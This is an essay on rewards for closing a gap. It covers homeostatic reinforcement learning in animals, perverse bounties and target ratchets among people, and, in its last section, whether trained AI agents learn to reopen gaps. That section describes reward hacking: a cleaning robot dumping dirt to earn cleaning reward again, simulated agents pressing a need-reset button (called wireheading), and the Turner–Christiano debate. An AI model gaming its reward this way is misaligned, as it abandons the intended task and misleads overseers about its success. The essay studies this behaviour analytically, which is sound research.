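### Rewarding the estimated reduction

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, the theory in which reward is a fall in drive, needs one change to cope with these results. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal calculates its reward from what food or water seems likely to do, judging by taste and smell, because digestion is too slow to provide the answer. If H is the internal state, K is the real effect of a meal and K̂ is the animal's estimate of it, the reward is

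D(H) − D(H + K̂),

while the body itself moves to H + K.

The estimate is about right for water taken by mouth, but it is zero for water delivered by tube because the animal tastes nothing. Water by tube therefore quenches thirst without rewarding the peck. In simulations of McFarland's experiment, agents with this reward behaved like his birds. Agents that received water by mouth began using the yellow key and stopped at the setpoint, while agents that received it by tube stopped using both keys.

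An estimate of exactly zero can't always be right. Keramati and Gutkin cite Miller and Kessen for the claim that food by tube is sometimes unrewarding, but the rats in that study did learn from it, though more slowly. Under the theory, the estimate could depend on signals from the gut as well as the mouth, which would fit the glucose sensor. Yoshida and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment in which mice learned to prefer fluids based on how well they rehydrated the body.

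The same formula explains saccharin as an overestimate, and here it produces a real incentive to leave a gap open. Take an animal that is five units short of food and has a drive equal to the square of the shortfall. A real meal of one unit earns 25 − 16 = 9, the next earns 7, then 5, 3 and 1, and then the need is gone. A sip of saccharin that tastes like one unit also earns 9, but the shortfall stays at five, so the next sip earns 9 again. If γ is 0.9 and the animal never corrects its estimate, endless sipping is worth 90 and a full meal about 22. (This leaves out the energy that the body burns in the meantime.)

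Elliot Valenstein reported a choice of this kind in 1967. Well-fed rats preferred a 3% glucose solution to saccharin, but during 30 days of food restriction they preferred the saccharin. He noted that this did not always happen, and that when it did, rats could starve unnecessarily. The animal mismeasures the gap, like the robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. Unlike the robot, the animal gets more reward from the false measurement when the real gap is large.

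### Opening a gap in order to keep it small

Drive-reduction theory also could not easily explain why animals act before they have a need. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and on the first day the rats' temperature dropped markedly. Over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

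As with fever, the warming temporarily opens a gap but lowers the discounted total of the drive. Suppose alcohol lowers temperature by two degrees and the animal can first raise it by one. Its temperature is then one degree too high before the alcohol acts and one degree too low afterward, instead of normal and then two degrees too low. If drive is the square of the deviation and γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 1.9, compared with 3.6 for an animal that doesn't warm up first. In simulations, agents that could choose between warming up and doing nothing at the cue gradually learned to warm up.

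Skipping lunch before a feast may work in the same way. A diner who expects to eat four units in the evening does better to arrive four units below the setpoint than one unit below, because overshooting it by three is also a deviation. The hunger is then useful even if the diner doesn't value hunger itself.

Keramati and Gutkin predict that if an animal planning this way faces one event that will reduce its deficit and another that will increase it by the same amount, it should take the relief first. Suppose the animal is five units short, each event changes the shortfall by two, and the drive equals the shortfall. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, relief followed by loss earns 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and loss followed by relief earns −2 + 1.8 = −0.2. An animal that built up its hunger to enjoy eating would choose the opposite order. Keramati and Gutkin did not test the prediction on animals.

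### Staying within bounds

A learner has to try things before it can know that they are bad, and some departures from the setpoint are fatal. Keramati and Gutkin support their argument that animals need to discount with the example of an animal that heats itself to 45°C and then cools down again. In comments the journal published with the paper, one reviewer objected that no animal recovers from 45°C.

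Keramati and Gutkin answered with a simulation in which an agent started 30 units from its setpoint, without knowing which actions were good, and could move one unit up or down at each step. Over a million steps, one agent never went more than 40 units from the setpoint. A random walk of that length would typically end about 1,000 units from where it began, so learning kept the agent near its setpoint. In another run, with 100,000 agents taking 1,500 steps each, the average agent settled at the setpoint and the largest deviation was 61 units.

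The agents were safe because a long run of steps in one direction is unlikely at first. An agent moving at random has about one chance in a thousand of taking ten outward steps in a row. Once it turns back and revisits a state, it has already learned that moving outward from there brought a loss.

Agents also stayed within bounds when γ was 0 and when it was 1, although with γ at 1 there is no discounting, so a detour that returns to its start loses no reward overall. The undiscounted agents probably stayed because a learner receives the penalty for each outward step immediately and has to learn separately that returning would make up for it. The simulation does not fully resolve the reviewer's point, because nothing in it was fatal. At least one agent reached about twice its starting distance from the setpoint, and an animal with a fatal limit at 50 would have died.

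### A bonus that ignores need

The reviewing editors raised a broader problem: people and animals overeat and take drugs, which does nothing for their stability. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin added a term for food that is rich in fat, sugar or salt:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K) + T,

where T is a bonus that does not depend on need. They simulated agents that started 50 units below the setpoint. With ordinary food, the agents settled at the setpoint. With rich food that had the same nutritional content, they ate more and settled above it. When both kinds were available, they preferred the rich food and again settled too high.

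For a single need with a squared drive, a bonus of T per portion has the same effect on eating as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), where K is the number of units each portion provides. If T is 4, the animal eats as if its setpoint were two units higher when a portion provides one unit, and half a unit higher when it provides four. So the model predicts that, for the same bonus, less nourishing treats distort eating more.

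In the extreme case, K is zero and the formula gives no stopping point. The animal gets T each time, however often it has received T before. This describes Olds and Milner's rats reasonably well, though it only restates that the current was rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory applies only to rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily quantity, which leaves out company and novelty. The unfinished copulation in Sheffield's experiment does not fit easily either.

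A bonus can also make it worthwhile to reopen the gap, despite the two-sided reward's penalty for doing so. Suppose an animal at its setpoint could get rid of one unit of food and eat a unit of rich food at the next step. It would lose 1 and then gain 1 + T. With γ = 0.9, it gains overall whenever the bonus T is greater than about 0.11. The small battery saving made the cleaning machine dump its dirt again for the same reason.

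### Tests on brains and machines

Another reviewer asked for a model that could be fitted to one set of data and then reproduce another without further adjustment. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) comes close. The researchers fitted simulated agents to the way sodium-deprived rodents seek salt. The same agents then accounted for the rodents' release of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells release in response to rewards and signs of them. The dopamine response to the taste of sodium grew with deprivation and shrank as the need was met.

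Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, tested the link between need and reward more directly by stimulating AgRP neurons, which promote eating, to create artificial hunger. Dopamine neurons then responded more strongly to cues that predicted food, even more than in natural hunger, but not to cues that predicted water. This fits a reward that depends on the particular need, but fits poorly with Hull's idea of a general drive that energises all behaviour.

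An animal's dopamine response can depend on what other rewards are available as well as on need, but the formula for drive reduction has no term for those other rewards. In *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement* (2026), rats pressed levers for tasty food, for contact with another rat, or to avoid or escape a mild shock. Their dopamine response before pressing for food was about twice as large when food was the only reward available as when all three were.

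Studies with artificial agents instead test whether the reward produces sensible behaviour when the agent's body keeps using up its resources. In the original model, an agent could reach its setpoint once and then do nothing. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, gave an agent a body that used up four resources and became tired and sleepy. The agent could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep in a small two-dimensional world, and had to learn how its own body worked. By the end of training, it had learned where each resource was and valued being near whichever one it lacked. Yoshida and colleagues report that this kind of reward has also worked in physical robots.

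*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) comes closer to testing whether an agent will keep a gap open, though it had another purpose. One simulated agent controlled the food and could eat it or pass it to a partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low, with a 10% chance of falling at each step. The game ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps. In some runs, the drive of the agent with the food included half of its partner's drive, while in others that agent could only observe whether its partner was hungry.

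Agents that could only observe a partner's hunger rarely passed any food. Agents whose own drive included the partner's hunger passed food often enough to keep both alive for long periods. These agents would not have gained by letting a partner go hungry to be rewarded for feeding it later, because relieving the hunger earned a reward of about 1.47 before scaling and its onset brought an equal penalty. Agents that could also see the partner's energy level learned to pass food when the partner needed it.

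### Preferring what relieved hunger

Some animals seem to prefer things connected with deprivation. In 2004, Barnaby Marsh, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Alex Kacelnik trained starlings with two coloured keys that gave the same food. In training, the birds met one key only when they were hungry and the other only after they had been fed. Given a choice, they preferred the key from the hungry sessions, whether or not they were hungry at the time. Lorena Pompilio, Kacelnik and Spencer Behmer found the same preference in locusts in 2006, using smells instead of keys, and another group including Kacelnik found it in banded tetras, a small fish, in 2009. In one experiment, starlings chose a key with a longer wait for food because they had learned about it when hungrier.

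This is usually called state-dependent valuation. An animal remembers how much good an option did it, and the same food does more good when the animal is hungrier. If drive is the square of the deficit, a one-unit meal gives a reward of 9 to an animal five units short and 3 to an animal two units short. An animal that remembers these rewards will later value the option it ate when hungrier more highly, even though both options now provide the same benefit.

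*A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) explains why the stored numbers do not adjust. A habit records how good an action was but not what it produced, so an animal acting from habit cannot recalculate the action's value when its hunger changes. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a rise in hunger strengthens all habits together. If it strengthens them in the same proportion, their ranking stays the same. An animal that remembered which food each key delivered could work out that the keys were equally good.

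Such habits can be closely tied to a place. Young (1949) describes rats that preferred one food to another and then went without the second until they showed marked signs of needing it. They still chose the first food in the apparatus where they had been trained, but chose the food they needed in a new maze. For several days they held both preferences at once.

The starlings, locusts and fish preferred whatever had relieved their hunger, which is different from preferring hunger. A starling's choice of key in the tests did not make it any hungrier, and the birds could never skip a meal to enjoy the next one more. To test whether they wanted the hunger itself, an experimenter would have to offer the same food with and without a period of hunger before it. State-dependent valuation could lead an animal to choose hunger if its stored values included the meal and omitted the wait, but nothing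 in these results indicates that animals do this.

Experiments that directly manipulate the hunger neurons give mixed evidence about whether hunger itself is unpleasant. In 2015, Nicholas Betley and colleagues found that mice avoided flavours and places they had experienced while their AgRP neurons were active. This supports Hull's view of hunger as a state that animals try to escape. A year later, Yiming Chen, Zachary Knight and colleagues found that a brief burst of activity in the same neurons before a meal made food more rewarding for many minutes afterwards, and that the activity could itself act as a reward. Hunger may therefore feel different when food is on its way. The second result comes closest to showing that an animal could value a deficit, but the experimenters produced the activity with light, and the mice did not have to go without food to get it.

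The preference for options learned when hungry is also not universal. Capaldi, Myers and colleagues (1983), in *Conditioned flavor preferences based on hunger level during original flavor exposure*, found the opposite preference in rats. The rats received food every other day and drank flavoured solutions, sweetened with either saccharin or sucrose, 16 or 40 hours after the food arrived. The table shows the percentage of the rats' intake in later tests that was wintergreen, by how hungry they had been when they first drank that flavour.

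| Experiment and solution | Wintergreen first drunk at low hunger | Wintergreen first drunk at high hunger |
|---|---|---|
| 1, saccharin | 44 | 25 |
| 1, sucrose | 45 | 44 |
| 2, saccharin | 79 | 61 |
| 2, sucrose | 45 | 37 |
| 3, saccharin | 70 | 15 |
| 3, sucrose | 46 | 38 |

In every row, rats drank more of the flavour if they had learned about it when less hungry. For sucrose, the difference was small in the first experiment and not statistically reliable in the third. The preference lasted through 28 days of testing in the second experiment. It did not depend on how hungry the rats were during the tests.

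Capaldi and colleagues first thought that a small taste of food might be unpleasant to a very hungry rat, because it sets off digestion but provides too little to digest. The third experiment was evidence against this, because the rats received 40 millilitres of solution, up to eight times as much as before, and their preference for the flavour they had drunk when less hungry was if anything stronger. Capaldi and colleagues suggest instead that the solutions tasted better to a less hungry rat. Saccharin relieves no hunger, so its results do not contradict the idea that animals value what relieved them. The sucrose results are harder to reconcile with that idea, because 40 millilitres contained about 13 calories and the rats still showed no preference for the flavour they had drunk when hungrier.

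### The end of pain

The end of pain can be pleasant, and a stimulus that arrives with the relief can become attractive. Hiromu Tanimoto, Martin Heisenberg and Bertram Gerber (2004) found that fruit flies avoided a smell that had come before an electric shock and approached one that had come just after it. Edita Navratilova and colleagues (2012) found that rats with a surgical wound came to prefer a chamber where they had received pain relief, while rats without a wound did not.

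As with the starlings, the flies preferred something that had accompanied relief, and none chose to be shocked. A person can even respond both positively and negatively to the same cue. Marta Andreatta and colleagues (2010) showed volunteers a shape just after a painful shock. The shape later reduced their startle response to a loud noise, which is a sign of positive feeling, but they rated it as unpleasant. They had learned to associate the shape with both relief and pain.

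Siri Leknes and colleagues (2013) showed that relief depends on comparison. Volunteers who expected either moderate or intense heat sometimes rated the moderate heat as pleasant, but they found the same heat unpleasant when the alternative was milder. People can therefore feel relief at being spared something worse, even if their pain hasn't fallen. The gap they feel closing may be the one between what they feared and what they got, though this doesn't give them a reason to seek pain.

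Self-injury also does not establish that people seek pain for the relief they feel when it ends. Joseph Franklin and colleagues (2013) found that the end of a painful shock improved mood both in people with a history of self-injury and in people without one. If almost everyone feels this relief, it cannot by itself explain why a few people injure themselves. Many of them describe trying to escape distress they already feel, in which case the gap was open before the injury.

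In a 2014 study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, people sat alone in a room for 15 minutes with nothing to do except think or give themselves a mild electric shock. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once, although all of them had said they would pay to avoid it. Boredom explains this better than relief does, because anyone who wanted to be free of the shock could have just not pressed the button. It is similarly unclear whether people use saunas, exercise hard or eat very hot food for the relief afterwards. They may enjoy the sensation, the company or the sense of having managed it, and even those who look forward to the end may have other reasons for doing it.

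### Feeling good about the speed of progress

Charles Carver and Michael Scheier (1990) proposed that feelings depend on how fast a gap is closing. In their theory, one process compares a person's situation with a goal and works to reduce the difference. A second process compares the speed of that reduction with an expected speed. Progress faster than expected feels good, slower progress feels bad, and progress at the expected speed produces no particular feeling.

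This sounds like an invitation to keep gaps open, since a person who has reached the goal can make no more progress. But suppose the feeling on each day equals the distance covered that day minus the expected distance, and the person wants the largest total without discounting. The sum is then

starting gap − final gap − expected speed × number of days.

Going backwards and catching up adds nothing to the first two terms and takes extra days. Suppose someone expects to cover one unit a day but slips back four units over two days and regains them over the next two. The daily feelings are −3, −3, +1 and +1, which total −4. Adjusting expectations doesn't make the detour worthwhile either. If the expected speed is always yesterday's speed, the daily feelings add up to the last speed minus the first. Reopening the gap would be worthwhile only if the person felt the progress more than the setback,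 or could cause the setback without noticing it.

In Carver and Scheier's theory, good feelings are a sign that a person is ahead of schedule, and the person responds by easing off and attending to other things rather than trying to maximise the feeling. Coasting closes a gap more slowly, but people do it to save effort for other goals, and they give up some pleasure instead of prolonging it.

Christopher Hsee and Robert Abelson (1991) tested whether the speed of a change affects satisfaction apart from the outcome itself. They asked people about outcomes that changed by the same amount at different speeds. People were more satisfied with fast improvements than with slow ones, and they preferred slow declines to fast ones. The level of the outcome and the total change also affected satisfaction.

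In a later experiment by Lawrence, Carver and Scheier (2002), people did a difficult judgement task and received false reports of their performance. Everyone's reported score ended at the same level, but some people's had risen to it and others' had fallen. Mood improved in the people whose scores rose and worsened in those whose scores fell.

Surprise could account for much of this. A person who climbs from a low score keeps doing better than expected. In a 2014 study by Robb Rutledge and colleagues, people's momentary happiness in a gambling game depended more on whether they had recently done better than expected than on how much they had won. If the good feeling comes from surprise, deliberately opening a gap would be a poor way to get it, because people can foresee the recovery they have planned. None of these experiments let people make things worse so that they could improve again.

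When people choose the order of events, they sometimes seem to accept a larger gap now for the pleasure of watching it shrink. George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (1993) asked people to imagine spending one weekend with friends and another with an unpleasant aunt, and most chose to see the aunt first. In a 1991 survey by Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman, most visitors to a Chicago museum preferred wages that rose over several years to wages that fell, though the total was the same and the falling wages paid more early on. Keramati and Gutkin predict the opposite order for animals.

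People may have chosen improvement for other reasons. They can look forward to seeing friends all week and may want to get the visit to the aunt over with. Someone with rising wages avoids the annoyance of a pay cut and doesn't need discipline to save, and several of the museum visitors gave reasons like these. Both studies also fixed the total in advance, so participants gave up little by choosing improvement. A stricter test would measure how much people would give up from the total in order to start lower.

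## People paid for reducing a problem

People paid by a government or an employer to reduce a problem can read the terms, work out which behaviour earns the most and plan months ahead. A bounty on pests gives them a reason to do so. It is close to a one-sided gap reward, since a hunter earns money for each animal killed and loses nothing when the animals multiply. Breeding the animals is profitable if the bounty, discounted for the time they take to grow, exceeds the cost of raising them. That cost discourages breeding in the same way as a penalty for reopening the gap.

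### Rats, cobras and pigs

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi, who feared disease, offered one cent for each rat's tail. According to FEE, an American foundation that promotes free markets, people brought in tens of thousands of tails a day, but observers soon saw live rats without tails. Hunters were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. Officials also discovered rat farms in the suburbs. A hunter who released a tailless rat collected the reward without closing the gap, and the rat's offspring would supply more tails. A rat farmer earned money without changing the number of rats in the city, unless some escaped.

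The historian Michael Vann described the episode in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003). *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, a later book by Vann and Clarke, prints colonial newspapers, memoirs and official reports alongside the story. The reported total of hundreds of thousands of dead rats covers only April to June 1902. Nobody knows how many more were killed after that, or what share of the tails came from rat farms.

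There is almost no evidence for the better-known story about cobras in Delhi. In the usual version, British officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred them, then released them when the payments stopped. Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, credits the term "cobra effect" to a 2001 book by the German economist Horst Siebert and finds little evidence that the events happened. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) agrees. The Dish's *When A Bounty Produces A Bounty* (2012) quotes a finance professor who attributes the scheme to "the British governor, or whoever". Unintended Consequences' *The Cobra Effect Redesigned* describes a search for original documents that found none, and concludes that the events never happened. The story illustrates the incentive, but it is not evidence that anyone acted on it.

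A bounty on feral pigs at Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, left much better records. From June 2007 the base paid hunters $25 for each tail, and in January 2008 it raised the price to $40 after complaints about the cost of fuel. Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017), in *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, report that hunters killed 1,138 pigs by February 2008. The programme cost $57,296, or about $50 a pig, of which $35,950 went on bounties and the rest on traps and bait. (The bounty total works out at 638 tails at the lower price and 500 at the higher.)

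The base wanted to eradicate the pigs, but camera surveys in two areas pointed to a growing population.

| Measure | South, first survey | South, last survey | North, first survey | North, last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs per square kilometre | 1.52 | 3.52 | 1.58 | 1.95 |
| Pigs per family group | 4.0 | 13.3 | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| Young per adult female | 1.06 | 3.38 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Hunters killed 78 pigs in the south area during the surveys. The first density estimate implies that only about 76 pigs lived there, yet density more than doubled. Births, pigs arriving from elsewhere and an undercount at the start could all have contributed.

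Ditchkoff and colleagues suspect that pig density rose because of plentiful food and the hunters' choice of targets. A severe drought was ending, the autumn acorn crop was unusually large, and hunters put out 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of kitchen waste as bait. In the north area, where the base banned baiting, trapping and night hunting, the rise in density was within the margin of error. Adult males made up 45% of the kills in the south, although the number of females largely determines how fast a herd grows. The bounty may also have led to little extra hunting, since hunters had killed an average of 939 pigs a year without it.

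None of this establishes that the bounty made the problem worse. The bounty covered the whole base, so there was no unpaid area for comparison, and the cameras started recording nearly two months after payments began. An earlier study estimated that the south area had 2.74 pigs per square kilometre in 2006. If the estimates are comparable, about three fifths of the later rise only returned the population to that level.

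Ditchkoff and colleagues mention farming for bounties in other programmes, but describe none at Fort Benning. The hunters there had less to gain from letting pigs breed than a rat farmer has from breeding rats, because they shared one wild herd. Suppose a hunter spares a sow that goes on to raise six young, and the 29 people who killed pigs in the south area all have an equal chance of shooting them. At $25 a tail the young are worth $150, but the hunter gave up $25 by sparing the sow and can expect only about $5 of that $150.

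The hunters also had little reason to eliminate the pigs. Pigs become harder to find as their numbers fall, and any hunter could move to a better spot or stop. Lewis et al. (2022) found that managers in central Alabama could eliminate wild pigs by removing whole family groups, but a payment per tail gives no extra reward for killing the last member of a group.

### Targets that rise after good results

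People can also keep a problem going by solving less of it than they could, and they have a reason to when good results today raise tomorrow's target. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) quotes a worker from a 1931 book who had noticed that bosses expect more from people who produce more, and whose answer was "never to work at anything like full capacity".

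Weitzman's *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1979, published in a journal in 1980) gave the argument its standard mathematical form. An enterprise has to weigh a higher bonus now against a harder target later.

A two-year example with invented numbers shows when a worker gains by holding back. The worker earns $10 for each unit above target, loses $10 for each unit below it, and counts the effort of producing y units as a cost of y²/2 dollars. With fixed targets, the worker does best to produce 10 units a year, because the effort of producing any more would cost more than the $10 earned per unit. Now suppose that each unit produced in the first year raises the second year's target by half a unit, and that γ is 0.9.

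Cutting first-year output from 10 units to 6 costs the worker $40 in bonus and saves $32 in effort, for a net loss of $8. It also lowers the second year's target by two units, which is worth $20 a year later, or $18 now, so the worker gains $10 overall. The best first-year output for the worker is 5.5 units. In the second year, the worker has no later target to keep low and produces 10.

In general, if b is the bonus per unit and w is the amount by which each unit raises the next target, the worker stops where the effort of one more unit costs

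b(1 − γw).

Any positive w therefore makes workers hold back somewhat. When w is 1, the scheme pays for improvement on last year and charges the same for decline, so it is a two-sided gap reward. In every year but the last, a worker with γ = 0.9 then has only a tenth of the incentive that a fixed target would give. That may be too little to get someone to close a gap when closing it takes fresh effort every year.

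### Schools paid for their pupils' gains

Holding back is hard to detect. In Weitzman's model, people who work for an unlimited number of periods hold back by the same amount in each one, and a badly set target could produce the same pattern. Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, avoided this problem by comparing schools that keep their pupils for different numbers of years.

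From the 1996–97 school year, North Carolina paid the principal and every teacher $750 if their school's test scores grew by more than a target amount, and $1,500 if growth passed a target 10% higher. The larger bonus was about 5% of a typical experienced teacher's salary. The state set the targets from the same pupils' scores a year earlier, so a strong result in fifth grade made the sixth-grade target harder. A school that ran to eighth grade had to meet that harder target itself, while a school that ended at fifth grade left it to the school its pupils attended next.

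If schools hold back, fifth-grade scores should rise more after the reform in schools that end at fifth grade than in schools that continue past it. The difference should be smaller in fourth grade, because both kinds of school still have at least one later target. The table gives the rise in average scores, adjusted for the characteristics of pupils, teachers and schools.

| Grade | Schools ending at fifth grade | Schools ending at eighth grade | Difference |
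|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 8.77 | 7.31 | 1.46 |
| Fourth | 7.52 | 7.05 | 0.47 |

Macartney takes the difference between the last two figures, 0.99 points, as the effect of holding back. Subtracting the fourth-grade difference removes anything that affected both grades equally, such as richer families moving towards one kind of school. Depending on the adjustments, the effect was 4.7% to 5.9% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. A comparison with schools ending at sixth grade gave 3.9% to 5.6%. The effect is not trivial, since earlier studies attributed 8% to 15% of a standard deviation to teachers.

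Macartney did not observe effort directly. Principals could also have moved their better teachers to the final grade, and the evidence suggests that some did. In the comparison with schools ending at eighth grade, about half of the effect came from teachers who had stayed in the same grade, and this half most clearly reflects effort. The comparisons also rely on only about 100 schools of each longer type, many of them rural. Among schools that never changed the grades they taught, the effect was larger in the eighth-grade comparison but no longer statistically reliable in the sixth-grade one.

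Scores rose after the reform in all three kinds of school, so the ratchet seems to have made the improvement smaller without eliminating it. Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2018) found in *Teacher Performance and Accountability Incentives* that the same teachers added more to their pupils' scores when the state's incentives got stronger.

A target based on past results doesn't always reward a school for holding back. Pupils who learn more this year start the next year ahead, which helps the school meet a higher target. In Macartney's model, the school has a reason to hold back only if the target rises by more than that head start. A state could remove the incentive by raising targets less, but schools might then try less hard because the targets would be easier to meet.

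### Where paying for improvement worked

In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision* (2025), Abeler, Huffman and Raymond studied a warehouse where people collect products for online orders. When the firm added a bonus for working faster than a fixed target, output rose by about 12.5% compared with a second warehouse. The workers had little opportunity to keep the gap open. Customers created the orders, scanners recorded each item by the minute, and the firm promised not to change the targets without ample warning, so workers who slowed down for a week lost money and gained nothing later.

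The firm then let Abeler and colleagues test movable targets on some of its 1,294 new employees, whom they randomly divided into two groups. For three weeks both groups had the same fixed targets, but one group knew that its own speed would count for half of its next targets. Abeler and colleagues calculated that fully rational workers in that group would slow down by at least 5.5%. Those workers slowed down by 0.1%, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a second experiment, which lasted ten months and based targets on a group's speed, output fell by 1%.

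Most of the workers had apparently not noticed that holding back would earn them more. In an online task with the same kind of scheme, 19% of warehouse workers mentioned the effect on later pay when they described the best strategy. With a simpler version, 44% mentioned it, and workers held back more.

The Chilean salespeople studied by Bojilov and colleagues understood their scheme much better. About half of their pay depended on monthly sales goals, and until August 2016 many supervisors set the goals as they pleased, some raising them sharply after a good month and others hardly at all. The company then replaced these supervisors' judgement with one formula for everyone, which strengthened this ratchet for some salespeople and weakened it for others. Where it weakened by one standard deviation, sales rose by 19% on average, and the first small amount of ratcheting hurt sales the most.

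Under the formula, each extra sale still raised later goals by a total of one sale, spread over the following year. Daily sales were 11.8% lower when salespeople had reached 90% to 100% of the month's goal than when they had reached less than 80%. Bojilov and colleagues see this as further evidence that salespeople held back, though the commission also stopped growing at 125% of the goal, which could explain part of a late-month slowdown. Unlike the warehouse's new recruits, the salespeople had years to learn how their goals moved, and their contracts made the change permanent.

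They also worked for the country's largest drinks company, so few rivals could offer them better terms. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found that workers in a laboratory labour market held back substantially, but competition between firms or between workers nearly eliminated this.

People may have no reason to hold back even when good results raise their next target. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2022) found from nine annual surveys of managers that employers raised targets after good years. The managers still rated the new targets as easier to reach than the old ones, especially where they could trust the employer's long-term promises. A good year had apparently improved their prospects by more than it had raised the target.

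## Whether a trained agent comes to want the gap

A trained agent may not come to want the gap, even when keeping it open would earn the most reward. The rat farmers of Hanoi wanted money, and they could work out from the terms of the bounty that more rats meant more money. A trained agent usually isn't given any terms. It starts with some tendencies, and training strengthens the ones that happen to bring reward. People often infer that because training favours whatever earns reward, the agent will prefer the gap to persist. But the agent may never learn to keep the gap open, and if it does learn, it may still want something other than an open gap.

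### Why a capable agent might find the loop

Much of the dispute centres on Turner's (2022) essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which denies that training on reward generally produces agents that want reward. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He argued that once a system understands the world well, it tends to earn more reward by choosing whatever seems likely to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually select for pursuing reward.

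Lukas Finnveden added that it matters how often the two rules disagree. If they disagree only in an extreme case, such as the agent seizing control of its reward, the agent may settle on completing the task before it meets that case. If they disagree slightly almost everywhere, an agent that just completes the task keeps losing a little reward. The one-sided gap reward is closer to the second situation, because the rules disagree whenever the floor is clean and dirt is within reach.

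An agent that plans may enter the loop without first discovering it by trial and error. Suppose a cleaning machine with a discount factor γ of 0.9 has trained only on dirty floors, under the one-sided gap reward. It has learned that a dirty floor is worth 1, because cleaning it earns 1, and that a clean floor is worth 0, because nothing is left to clean. Someone then gives it a bag of dirt, and it correctly predicts that dumping the dirt would make a clean floor dirty. Waiting on the clean floor is worth 0.9 × 0 = 0 and dumping is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the machine dumps the dirt at the first opportunity.

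Under the two-sided gap reward, a machine that knew about the penalty for dumping would leave the bag alone. If it had never dumped anything, it might wrongly expect no penalty. It would then dump once, lose 1 and learn that dumping is penalized.

Both arguments assume that learners get reasonably close to the best policy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a case where they did not. Simulated agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three needs that grew at every step, and they received a two-sided gap reward for relieving them. Seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors relieved these needs. Some agents had a button that reset every need to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

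Yet the agents could earn more by reaching the goal. The terms cancel as in Keramati and Gutkin's theorem, so relieving needs could earn at most 0.75 in total, the starting drive, however often the agent pressed the button. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, pressing it once or twice and then reaching the goal earned at least 1.46. Metoyer calls the failure wireheading, which means tampering with one's own reward, but the agents' choices stayed close to random. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press the button about 91 times in a full episode of 640 steps, so frequent pressing is poor evidence that these agents had come to want to press it. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored performance on the task in every run.

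Nine other agents, which had no button, learned to pick up and drop the key repeatedly. Their return averaged −0.94, while a good route to the goal returned at least 0.97 on every layout. An observer who inferred from their behaviour that the loop gave the highest return would have been wrong.

A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), used an automated search to choose the needs and their strengths, keeping the versions that helped agents learn most. A free reset button still cut the average success rate during training from 83% to 14%. The reward had worked well in every earlier test, but none of those tests had included this exploit.

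### Turner's objection

Turner treats reward as an event that changes the agent, not necessarily something the agent cares about. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to make similar decisions again. But the thoughts behind those decisions were mostly about the friends, the shop and the pizza, so the person may come to value those things instead of reward. Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, then withdrew this as a general claim and revised the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

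Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later works out that the button causes its reward. Training has strengthened its handling of rubbish, not any interest in the button, so it has no evident reason to seize the button. It may even have a reason not to, if it foresees that pressing the button would train it to do that instead of binning rubbish.

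Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors a liking for reward no more than a liking for goals or red objects.

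The proofs that learners reach the best policy don't support the inference either, because they hold only for an agent that tries everything, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

Applied to gaps, the argument is that if a machine has never dumped dirt, training has never strengthened dumping. The machine may come to like cleaning, or clean floors. But this depends on the machine not discovering the loop by accident. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dumping dirt at each step on a clean floor, it has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 such steps without dumping, and almost no chance of getting through 100,000.

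Turner proposes keeping the reward button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do. Designers can rarely do the same with a gap, because the actions that reopen one are often ordinary movements, such as stepping back or putting something down. The simulated bicycle rider learned to ride in circles without any understanding of its reward. Turner's approach therefore works better against tampering than against reopening a gap.

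### Agents that plan

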